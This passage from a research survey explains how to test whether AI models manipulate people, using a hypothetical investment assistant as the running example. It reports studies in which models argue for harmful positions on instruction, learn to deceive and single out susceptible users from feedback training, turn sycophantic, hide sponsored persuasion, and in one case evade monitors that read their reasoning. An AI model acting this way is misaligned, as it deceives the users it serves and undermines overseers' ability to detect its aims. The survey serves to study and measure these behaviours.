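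Intent also matters because many definitions, including Susser and colleagues', and some laws require it. Carroll and colleagues point out that market manipulation has to be intentional to break the law in the United States, but not in Britain. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator only has to intend to reach some aim and be reckless about how, and need not be aware of manipulating anyone. On her view, it would be enough for the assistant to aim for a sale and disregard how it made one.

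Researchers have proposed several formal tests of intention, none of which depends on whether a model has a mind. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea behind most of them with a woman who waters her plants. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

### What the training rewards

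A tester can look for an incentive before the system produces any output. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with the causal influence diagrams described earlier, in which a path of arrows runs from the assistant's advice, through the user's confidence in the risky fund, to the purchase that earns the reward.

Everitt and colleagues call what they are looking for an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the assistant can give either a balanced comparison, which leaves her confidence at 40%, or a one-sided pitch, which raises it to 80%. Suppose also that her chance of buying equals her confidence and that a purchase earns a reward of 1. The pitch then has an expected reward of 0.8 and is the best choice. Now imagine that the assistant gives the pitch, but her confidence ends up where the balanced comparison would have left it. The expected reward drops to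 0.4. The pitch therefore earns its extra reward through her confidence, and the assistant has an incentive to control it. In symbols, there is an incentive on a variable X if, for some alternative decision d,

E[U with X set to the value it would take under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the reward and E is the expected value. The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy, meaning every way of choosing replies that earns the most reward.

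Such an incentive requires the path of arrows, but the path shows only that the incentive is possible. If the user would buy the fund at any confidence above 30%, she would buy it after either reply and her confidence would make no difference to the reward, even though the arrows would be the same. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

Its main use is in design. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing them. An investment company could similarly reward its assistant for recommending what a separate model predicts a customer would have wanted before the conversation. This only works if the prediction is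 based on preferences that earlier pitches haven't already influenced.

### Intending an act and intending its effect

An incentive belongs to the training set-up, and a model may never act on it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the agent instead, using the probabilities it assigns to outcomes and the value it places on them. An agent intends an action if three conditions hold:

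1. It performed the action.
2. It could have done something else.
3. By its own probabilities and values, no alternative had a higher expected value.

The pitch meets these conditions if the assistant values sales, but so would an honest comparison if the assistant valued honesty. Meeting them shows that the reply was deliberate, but not what its purpose was.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending an *effect* is more useful for manipulation. An agent intended an effect if some alternative action becomes at least as good for the agent once the effect is held fixed at the value the chosen action would give it. In the investment case, if the user's confidence were fixed at 80% regardless of what the assistant said, the assistant could sell the fund as well with the balanced comparison as with the pitch. The assistant therefore intended to affect her confidence.

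An agent may have several aims at once. In one example, Louis wants two people dead and plants a bomb where they are having lunch. He would still plant it if either death alone were certain anyway, so a test that treats only one death at a time as certain would suggest that he intended neither. Under the definition, he therefore intends the smallest set of effects that would remove his reason to act if they were all certain anyway. Using the smallest set also excludes side effects.

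The test's result can depend on which alternatives the tester considers. Suppose the company rewards the assistant for answering questions as well as for selling. If the tester compares the pitch with silence, the assistant intends it both to answer the user and to sell the fund. A balanced reply would also answer her, so if the tester uses that comparison instead, the assistant intends the pitch only to sell. A balanced reply seems the natural comparison for manipulation, but the tester has to choose it and report that choice.

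Ward and colleagues found a problem with another definition, which says that an agent intends a *particular* outcome only if that outcome is the best possible one for the agent. They imagine a video recommender that earns a reward whenever someone is watching. It earns the most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot make anyone fall asleep. The definition implies that the recommender intends users to fall asleep but does not intend the viewing it causes by showing addictive clips. Ward and colleagues' own definition avoids this problem because it allows an agent to intend only what it believes it can influence.

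### Ashton's conditions and the criminal law

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes criminal law as his starting point. In Carroll and colleagues' summary, his basic definition has four conditions:

1. The system had alternative actions.
2. It can observe when the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
4. The result benefits it.

An assistant that sees only the conversation can observe the user saying that she is convinced, but not whether she buys the fund. Under the second condition, it could therefore intend to change her stated belief but not intend the purchase. The third condition is the hardest to check. Ashton notes that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions, so there may be no forecast to inspect.

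The legal cases he collects settle some questions that the formulas leave open. Someone can intend a result that is unlikely, so an assassin who fires from a great distance and happens to hit can still be charged with murder. Someone also intends the means to an end. An English court found in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, if the assistant aims to make a sale and does so by changing the user's belief, it intended to change her belief.

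Criminal law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects that someone knows are virtually certain. The standard example is a man who bombs a plane for the insurance money but does not want to kill the passengers. If the assistant's pitch is virtually certain to make the user spend her emergency savings, and the assistant predicts this, it obliquely intends that outcome even if its reward does not depend on her savings. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude such effects from their definition. Ashton considers them especially important because he expects algorithms to cause more harm as a side effect than as an aim.

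### The adaptation test

All of these definitions except the incentive test depend on the model's own expectations and values, which nobody can reliably read off a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version that uses only behaviour. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons for acting. They prove that this test gives the same answer as their definition based on beliefs, provided the system always does the best it can under any change to its situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

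They first apply the test to a game-playing program from earlier research, which its developers had trained to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it went past the coin and on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A version trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end when a coin was put in front of it.

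Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was intended to get him to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

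For the investment assistant, the test could go like this:

1. Run the conversation many times with the instruction to promote the risky fund, and count the manipulative tactics.
2. Have the user mention that she has already bought the risky fund. If the tactics were there to get a sale, most of them should disappear.
3. Have her mention an unrelated purchase, such as a bicycle. The tactics should stay.
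4. Change the instruction so that the company earns the same from either fund. The tactics should disappear again.
5. Have her say that she has checked and there is no deadline. An assistant pursuing the sale should try something else.

Language models react to small changes in wording, so without the bicycle, a tester could mistake any change in the reply for a change in the model's plan.

The test can still mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognised the text until he named the explosive, or that naming it changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Similarly, in step 2, the assistant could start talking about paperwork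 and risk warnings because the customer has already bought a fund. The test can also miss an intention to sell. If the assistant is also trying to keep the customer talking, it may use all the same tactics even when the sale is guaranteed.

### Giving the model its goal

Most experiments avoid the problem by writing the goal into the prompt. The prompt establishes what the operator wants, and under the criminal law that Ashton describes, an operator who uses a tool to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had acted alone. But the model may refuse the goal, ignore it or produce something that merely resembles persuasion, so the prompt doesn't establish what the model is doing.

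The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures how often models go along with such a goal. Kowal, Timm and colleagues built it at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and describe it in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). They define an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. They deliberately did not measure whether the persuasion works, because testing that on people would be unethical for the worst topics, and an attempt that fails with one person may succeed with another.

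The test has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and extreme harms such as mass murder and human trafficking. The model under test is told to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. After each of the model's messages, an LLM judge decides whether the message attempts persuasion, and another model checks for refusals. The main results use the model's first message.

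Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics. On the extreme topics, GPT-4o attempted it in 59 out of 100 cases, although it always refused when the user asked directly for help with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it more thoroughly to refuse to take part in a crime than to refuse to talk someone else into one. Its refusal rate on these topics ranged from 9% to 39%, depending on the type of harm, and fell to 2% or less after fine-tuning designed to remove its safeguards.

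| Model | Attempts on extreme topics | Results from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 30% | 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 30% | 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | Near 0% | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near 0% | February 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% | February 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% | February 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | March 2026 |
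| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | March 2026 |
| o4-mini | 0% | March 2026 |

The remaining cases were not all refusals. Some models, notably Qwen3-32B, often replied without either refusing or arguing for the statement.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues told Google about their results and reported in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics than earlier versions. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* also reports large reductions for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. It still complied in 75% of the extreme cases after the team removed two sentences from the prompt that might have encouraged it. More reasoning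 made Gemini 3 Pro much more cautious but made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, whose compliance was already near zero. The March 2026 figures come from Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version of the test in a public library of AI evaluations, and cover only older models. The newest models in any of these results date from late 2025, and all three companies have since replaced them.

The judge is fairly reliable for this purpose. It agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 77% of messages about extreme topics, after the team excluded outright refusals as too easy. Five judges reading the same GPT-4o conversations put GPT-4o's attempt rate between 56% and 65%, a small range compared with the differences between models.

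As evidence about intent, an attempt to persuade shows that the model will adopt an operator's goal, at least as far as arguing for it. It doesn't show manipulation, because a good argument that light travels faster than sound counts as an attempt. A low score on extreme topics should also do little to reassure someone choosing between two funds, since promoting a fund is much closer to the harmless opinions on which every model complied. The Inspect Evals version also offers a neutral condition, in which the model is told to discuss the statement without persuading. Comparing the two conditions would be closer to an adaptation test, because it would show how much of the arguing depends on the goal.

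### Changing what manipulation pays

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. In each environment, they varied the incentive, the wording of the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to permitting it), and the difficulty, meaning how much the model needed manipulation to succeed. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

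| Environment | The model's task | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Split 100 tokens according to how much each side says it values them | How often it overstates its value by more than 10% |
| Debate | Argue the false side before three jurors | Whether the jurors' beliefs move its way |
| Village Commons | Contribute to a shared pool over eight rounds | How much it holds back |
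| Sales | Answer a buyer's five factual questions | Share of answers that are misleading or false |
| Committee | Rate four candidates, with a secret tie to one | How much it favours that candidate in its private ratings |
| Inbox Triage | Sort a user's email, with a hidden instruction to suppress a topic | How much more often it buries important messages on that topic |

Zaman and colleagues' bargaining experiment comes closest to the adaptation test. They set the penalty for lying at 0, 80 or 250, and at the highest level lying always lost more than it gained. At that level the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama, the only model without built-in reasoning, barely changed. Llama's overall rate of lying, 9.5%, was close to Claude's 11.9%, so a tester who only counted lies would have thought the two models much alike. Varying the penalty showed that Claude's lying depended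 on whether it was profitable and that Llama's mostly did not. Zaman and colleagues make no claims about intentions, but by the adaptation test this is evidence of intent for Claude and not for Llama.

The sales environment is the most similar to the investment case. The model has an accurate record of the product, including its known defects, and a program compares each answer with that record, so there is no LLM judge to validate. The quality of the product affected the model's honesty far more than the instructions or the incentive did. If the same is true of investments, an assistant might describe a decent risky fund honestly but mislead people about a bad one. A tester who tried only the decent fund would miss this.

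Zaman and colleagues also conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt has little effect unless it changes the rules of the task. The averages support this, but the models differed widely in Inbox Triage. Gemini and Grok responded to the stated incentive about as strongly as to the change in instructions, while the other four hardly responded to it. A line about sales targets in the investment assistant's prompt could therefore affect its behavior.

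Zaman and colleagues' best-known result comes from ranking the models in each environment under instructions that permitted manipulation. If some models were generally more manipulative than others, the rankings should be similar across environments. The average correlation of 0.055 between these rankings, mentioned earlier, covers only the first five environments because the team added Inbox Triage later to check its other findings. Four of the ten pairs of environments had negative correlations, meaning that models that ranked higher in one tended to rank lower in the other. The model that moved the jurors most in Debate was the least misleading in Sales.

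With only six models, any one of these correlations could easily be noise, so the average is more informative. If the five rankings were unrelated, their average correlation would typically fall within about 0.14 of zero, and it did. These results show no sign of a general tendency to manipulate, though six models are too few to rule out a weak one.

The scores also measure different things. Debate measures success at persuasion, which is efficacy rather than propensity. Village Commons mostly measures selfishness, and the Committee score comes from ratings the model gives before any discussion. A model could be dishonest in every environment and still rank low in Debate because it argues badly. The result is therefore better evidence against using one environment's score to predict another's than against a trait shared across environments.

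The models' responses did show some patterns. When the task was to misrepresent facts, as in Sales, difficulty mattered most. When it was to misrepresent or carry out future actions, as in Bargaining, instructions and incentives mattered more. Zaman and colleagues correctly predicted that Inbox Triage would follow the second pattern. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest, because the difference between the two kinds of task had a p-value of 0.106 after they adjusted for the small number of tasks. Individual models also showed tendencies that persisted across instructions. Llama still suppressed about a fifth of the targeted emails when instructed never to treat a topic differently, while Claude suppressed almost none under any instructions.

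### Stated reasoning and internal activations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can be the most direct evidence of a plan. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to show its reasoning. It wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once it had. The reasoning matched the behaviour, and the two together are more convincing than either alone. If the investment assistant wrote that the user seems anxious, so a deadline should work, that would be similarly strong evidence. *CogManip* relies on this kind of reasoning text for some of its labels.

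The absence of such a note proves much less, because stated reasoning can be incomplete or shaped by awareness of being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model recognised evaluations. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from these activations. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to identify the listener's personality, the persuader's strategy and whether persuasion had succeeded. The probes could find the point in a conversation at which the listener was persuaded. They did as well as asking a language model directly,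 and better in some settings, such as identifying the strategy, while using much less compute.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose its words. A model that is only reading a conversation may represent the persuader's strategy without having one of its own. To test for intent, a researcher would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the pitch changed, which amounts to an adaptation test inside the model. The researcher would still need to know what to look for. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system may use different concepts from people, so planning to influence someone might not look like planning to change a belief.

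### Manipulation learned from user feedback

A model can have the goal of influencing people even if no prompt or designer supplied it. Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023 that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to win that approval by any available means. One possible example they give is the authoritative tone that language models often take when they are wrong, which may have led human raters to approve of errors.

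*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that this could happen. Models trained on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style chats and booking assistance, learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception, though nobody had asked them to. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the rest normally. Adding safety training, or using an LLM judge to filter the training data, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

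The selective targeting is the strongest evidence of intent in that study, because the behaviour changed according to whether it was likely to work. Such targeting can also make an average misleading. If the investment assistant manipulated only the 2% of customers who were susceptible, and manipulated all of them, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two cases and have a 13% chance of containing none.

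That study used simulated users, but a milder problem soon appeared with real ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. Flattery is not always manipulation, but here too training had rewarded a way of pleasing users that the developer did not want.

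El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar effect in a task closer to selling funds. They trained models to write sales pitches that would appeal to simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. An investment company that trained its assistant this way could make it manipulative without giving it a secret instruction that an auditor could find. The auditor would need to compare the assistant before and after the training, testing it on customers who differ in how easily they give in to pressure.

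## Testing whether the person knew of the influence

Suppose the user buys the risky fund, and the next day a researcher asks her whether she knew what was going on. She might say yes because she knew she was talking to a machine, even if she didn't know that a company had instructed it to sell her that fund. There are at least four things she could have known, and she could have known some without the others.

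| What she may not know | In the investment case | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| That she is talking to an AI | She takes the assistant for a human adviser | Who or what were you talking to? |
| That it is trying to change her mind | She takes a sales pitch for a neutral comparison | What was the assistant trying to do? |
| Whose goal it serves | She sees that it prefers the risky fund, but thinks this is for her benefit | Who gains if you follow the advice? |
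| Which tactics it uses | She knows that it is selling, but believes the invented deadline | Which parts of the conversation moved you, and how? |

Researchers often hide one of these from participants but not others. In an experiment on Reddit, users did not know that some comments came from an AI, but in most chatbot experiments people know they are talking to one. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of people given a chatbot with no label still said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. One person who tried an early version of the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* knew the chatbot's aim but not its tactics, and reported feeling that it "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A claim that users were "unaware" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies what they were unaware of.

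### Open questions before leading ones

The safest first question is an open one, because it doesn't reveal what the researchers are looking for. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked an AI for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the AI had a hidden aim, such as commercial gain. Afterwards, participants described in their own words whether their view had shifted and what had influenced it. Later questions were more direct. One asked how manipulative the AI had been, and explained in brackets that this meant having a hidden incentive it was pushing them towards.

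Reading that item would have made anyone think of a hidden incentive, so if it had come first, it could have created the suspicion that the open question was supposed to detect. But someone who did suspect a sales pitch may not think to mention it when answering an open question. Open questions will therefore tend to underestimate awareness, and questions that mention the incentive will tend to overestimate it.

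Direct questions are also prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Carroll and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on asking people whether a system changed them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's awareness scale has three items, which cover whether the chatbot was trying to influence the participant's opinion, whether the participant was aware of this during the chat, and whether the participant could tell which strategies it was using. Agreeing with any of them counts as awareness, so people who tend to agree can score as aware even if they noticed nothing. People who had received no disclosure averaged about 4.6 out of 7. Some had surely worked out what the chatbot was doing, but the scale can't distinguish them from people who tend to agree. The item about strategies also doesn't check whether participants can name one.

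A good check on an awareness question is to also ask it of people who should answer "no." In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label remembered seeing one, but only 1.4% of those who saw just the AI label remembered a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive aim. People probably find it easier to imagine having seen an AI label because they expect one. Since false-alarm rates can differ this much between awareness questions, a tester needs a comparison group for each question.

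The timing of the question also matters, because once a researcher has revealed the hidden goal, people may sincerely believe that they had seen it all along. Before revealing the goal, the DISARM team therefore asked participants what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve. The team used the answers only for exploration and did not report how many people worked out the goal.

Some studies infer awareness from how fair people thought the AI was. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about contentious topics with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. The study reports that a majority were unaware of the bias and its influence. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, most participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". But such a rating partly measures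 agreement, because people who have come to agree with the suggestions will tend to find them reasonable. Someone could also notice a slant and still think it fair.

### Guessing the assistant's goal

A question with a right answer is harder to pass by being agreeable. The researcher could ask users of the investment assistant to choose its goal from four options: promoting the risky fund, promoting the safe fund, keeping them talking, or collecting personal data. Suppose 40% choose correctly. Some of them were guessing, and with four equally attractive options a guesser is right 25% of the time. The correction is:

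share who knew = (share correct − share correct by guessing) ÷ (1 − share correct by guessing)

This gives (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.20. Out of 100 users, 20 knew the goal, the other 80 guessed, and 20 of those 80 guessed correctly.

With only 100 users, the margin of error on the 40% is nearly 10 percentage points either way, so the share who knew could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 33%. Half of the correct answers were guesses, so there is only an even chance that this woman, who chose correctly, knew.

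The options are also unlikely to be equally attractive, because people who hear "investment assistant" may suspect a sales pitch whatever the assistant does. Asking the same question of people who used an assistant with no hidden goal would give a better baseline. If 35% of them also chose "promoting the risky fund", the estimate would fall to (0.40 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65, or about 8%. Adding a "don't know" option would reduce guessing, but cautious people might choose it even if they had a fair idea of the goal.

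### Marking the passages that worked

To find out whether someone recognised the tactics, a researcher can show her the transcript and ask her to mark whatever influenced her. The DISARM team did something close to this in interviews with 12 people before the main experiment. An interviewer scrolled back through each finished conversation and asked what the person had thought at particular points, and whether a message from before the first warning now read differently. The last question separates what people noticed at the time from what they noticed later.

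The marks are hard to score because there may be no reliable answer key. When two of the DISARM researchers independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies, they agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). If a user misses a tactic, trained readers might also disagree about whether it is there. She may also mark the passage that impressed her most, which may not be the one that changed her mind.

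Selective facts escape this method just as they escape labellers, because there is no passage to mark.

### Changing only what people are told

Researchers can also give two groups the same assistant and tell only one group about its aim, which doesn't require people to know what influenced them. Suppose confidence in the risky fund rises from 40% to 80% among uninformed users, but from 40% to 55% among informed users. Then 25 points of the 40-point shift depended on users not knowing the assistant's aim.

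The DISARM experiment used this design with 488 people in the United States. Each chose a topic on which they had earlier expressed a weak belief and low confidence, then exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot instructed to steer them towards a harmful aim without revealing it. Of these participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window. The other 238 saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on the interface tagged the chatbot's tactics and possible hidden incentives.

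People in the ordinary chat moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with the disclosures moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The disclosures also led people to see the chatbot's advice as more biased (an average of 5.6 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale) and to trust its good intentions less (3.5 compared with 5.0, also on a seven-point scale).

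The effect on belief is large, but the trustworthiness ratings are weaker evidence about awareness. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulative will rate it as less trustworthy, so these ratings mainly show that they took the notice in. Some may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and moved their belief ratings less. The interface revealed the aim, the incentive and the tactics together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The tags came from the chatbot's own record of the tactic it planned to use, made before it wrote each reply, and an ordinary warning system wouldn't have that record.

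Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment separates knowing that a chatbot is an AI from knowing its aim. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent label saying the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction not to admit that it was persuading them. The server running the chatbot had no record of which group anyone was in, so the chatbot could not adapt to the group.

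Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, by 13.1 with the AI label, and by only 6.3 when the aim was disclosed as well. The AI label failed because nearly everyone already knew they were dealing with an AI. The result is still awkward for the European Union, whose AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to ensure that people know this. Of the people who were also told the aim, 79% remembered that disclosure afterwards. An exploratory estimate found that it reduced the rise in support by 8.6 points among those who had taken it in, compared with 6.7 for the whole group.

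The experiment shows that many people would have discounted the chatbot's arguments if they had known its aim, and those who didn't know it had no chance to do so. This doesn't mean that half of the original shift was manipulation. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, and people may have discounted good arguments once they knew where those came from.

Other warnings have changed what people think of an AI without clearly reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version that added that this could harm their relationships. Both banners reduced trust in the chatbot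 and made it seem less objective. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The experiment can't quite rule out a small benefit, because the margins of error for people's sense of being right extended slightly past the smallest effect the team had decided would matter.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and their labels did not change that feeling. Warnings about the biased writing assistant also failed, whether people read them before or after using it. These people had worked the AI's suggestions into their own essays, which may make the resulting opinions feel like their own. The wording "may agree with you" may also have been too vague, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr named the exact position that the chatbot would promote. Given these results, a tester can't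 assume that a person who knew of the influence was safe from it.

### Sponsored answers

Advertising in chatbot answers comes closest to the investment assistant, because the person usually knows that she is using an AI but not that someone has paid for the recommendation. In an early experiment, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that worked personalised product placements into its replies. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Even when the ads were labelled, 49% did not notice any. Many noticed the products but did not think of them as advertising, so they did not recognise whose goal the content served. People rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies with no ads, but called the practice manipulative once they learned of it.

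Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices as well as opinions. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

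| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

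The detection score comes from two questions. Participants first answered whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who said yes then identified the products they thought the system had favoured. The score is the share of those products that were sponsored, and participants who said they had noticed nothing scored zero.

The second question checks the answers to the first. Among search-engine users who reported bias, only 24% of the products they named were sponsored, and naming products at random would give about 20%, so they had hardly detected anything. Only 22% of people who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported bias, but 80% of the products that group named were sponsored. Most chatbot users missed the influence because they never became suspicious. All participants had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, so ordinary customers might be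 even less suspicious.

The detection score in the labelled condition is strangely low, since people could see the word "Sponsored" beside the products. Some probably knew which books were sponsored but did not regard an openly labelled promotion as bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people noticed the labels but did not connect them to the way the chatbot argued. If so, people knew whose goal the chatbot served but did not recognise its tactics, and a single detection score doesn't measure the two separately.

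The labels did not significantly reduce the choice of sponsored books, but this doesn't show that they had no effect. People who saw the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, with a rough 95% interval from about 12 points less to 1 point more. The labelled and unlabelled groups also came from separate experiments a few weeks apart. In the last row, the instruction to hide the persuasion changed what the chatbot wrote as well as what people noticed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether the results for cheap books would carry over to financial products, where customers might look harder for hidden drawbacks.

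### Asking again after the debrief

A person who did not know of an influence at the time might accept it after learning about it. If the user discovers the secret instruction and says she would have wanted to hear the same arguments anyway, her complaint is weaker than if she feels cheated.

To test this, Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had selected or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search-engine group. In the chatbot groups, this was a net loss of about one in seven of those who had first kept their book.

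Most people kept their books, but this doesn't show that they accepted the persuasion, since someone can be annoyed at how she got a book and still want to read it. The fall may not be purely a rejection of the persuasion. It was just as large among people who had seen the "Sponsored" labels, though they had less to learn from the debrief. They may have missed what the labels meant, or they may have reacted to hearing that the study was about manipulation by AI.

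In the DISARM study, learning the truth afterwards had less effect than learning it during the conversation. People without disclosures rated their intention to follow the advice at 4.2 out of 7 before the debrief and 3.6 after it. The group with disclosures rated it at 3.2 before the debrief. The team did not measure belief again after the debrief, so nobody knows how much of the 15.3-point shift in belief remained.

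Acceptance is also easy to confuse with goodwill towards the researchers. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an earlier experiment on a biased writing assistant, reports exceptionally positive feedback from the 1,469 participants who returned for an explanation of the findings. But each received 50 cents for a task that typically took under two minutes, anyone who resented the experiment could stay away, and participants were asked to comment on the research. Shen and colleagues ask people whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong, but a person might condemn the AI's aim and still be content with her new opinion.

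It would be better to ask the person separately whether she still holds the belief and whether she is content with how she came to hold it. Even then, the influence may have shaped her judgement. If the assistant has convinced a user that the risky fund is excellent, she will find it easy to forgive the assistant for recommending it.

### Influence in the open

All of these measures assume that it matters whether the person knew of the influence. The strongest objection comes from open guilt-tripping, as in Barnhill's case of the father who talks his daughter out of her trip to New York. Suppose the assistant tells the user that it is an AI, that the company wants her to buy the risky fund, and that it will make her feel guilty until she does. It then reminds her daily that the adviser who set up her account will lose his bonus. She still thinks the fund has a 40% chance of beating the safe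 one, but she buys it to make the messages stop. She would pass every awareness test in this section, but most people would say the assistant had manipulated her.

Like the daughter, she had other options, so this was not coercion. Covertness is therefore better understood as one way influence can go wrong. Shen and colleagues treat it that way in their taxonomy. They list hiddenness as one of three main features of manipulation and include guilt among the tactics, and they don't require an influence to have every feature to count as manipulation.

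The experiments on labels support the objection less than they seem to. The people who chose sponsored books despite the labels may not have recognised the chatbot's tactics, so part of the influence may still have been hidden. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group knew the chatbot's aim and method and still moved by 6.3 points, but the chatbot argued with evidence, so some of that movement could have been ordinary persuasion. A clean test would have to use a tactic that gives people no good reason to change their minds, explain it to them fully, and measure whether it still works.

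Testers should therefore report awareness alongside the other measures, not use it to rule cases out. Counting only unaware users as possible victims would miss the guilt-tripped user. Measuring only beliefs would miss her too, because her estimate stayed at 40%. The evidence of manipulation is the gap between what she believed and what she did, so researchers studying open pressure have to record the purchase and ask whether she thought it was a good idea when she made it.

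## Running an experiment on changed beliefs and choices

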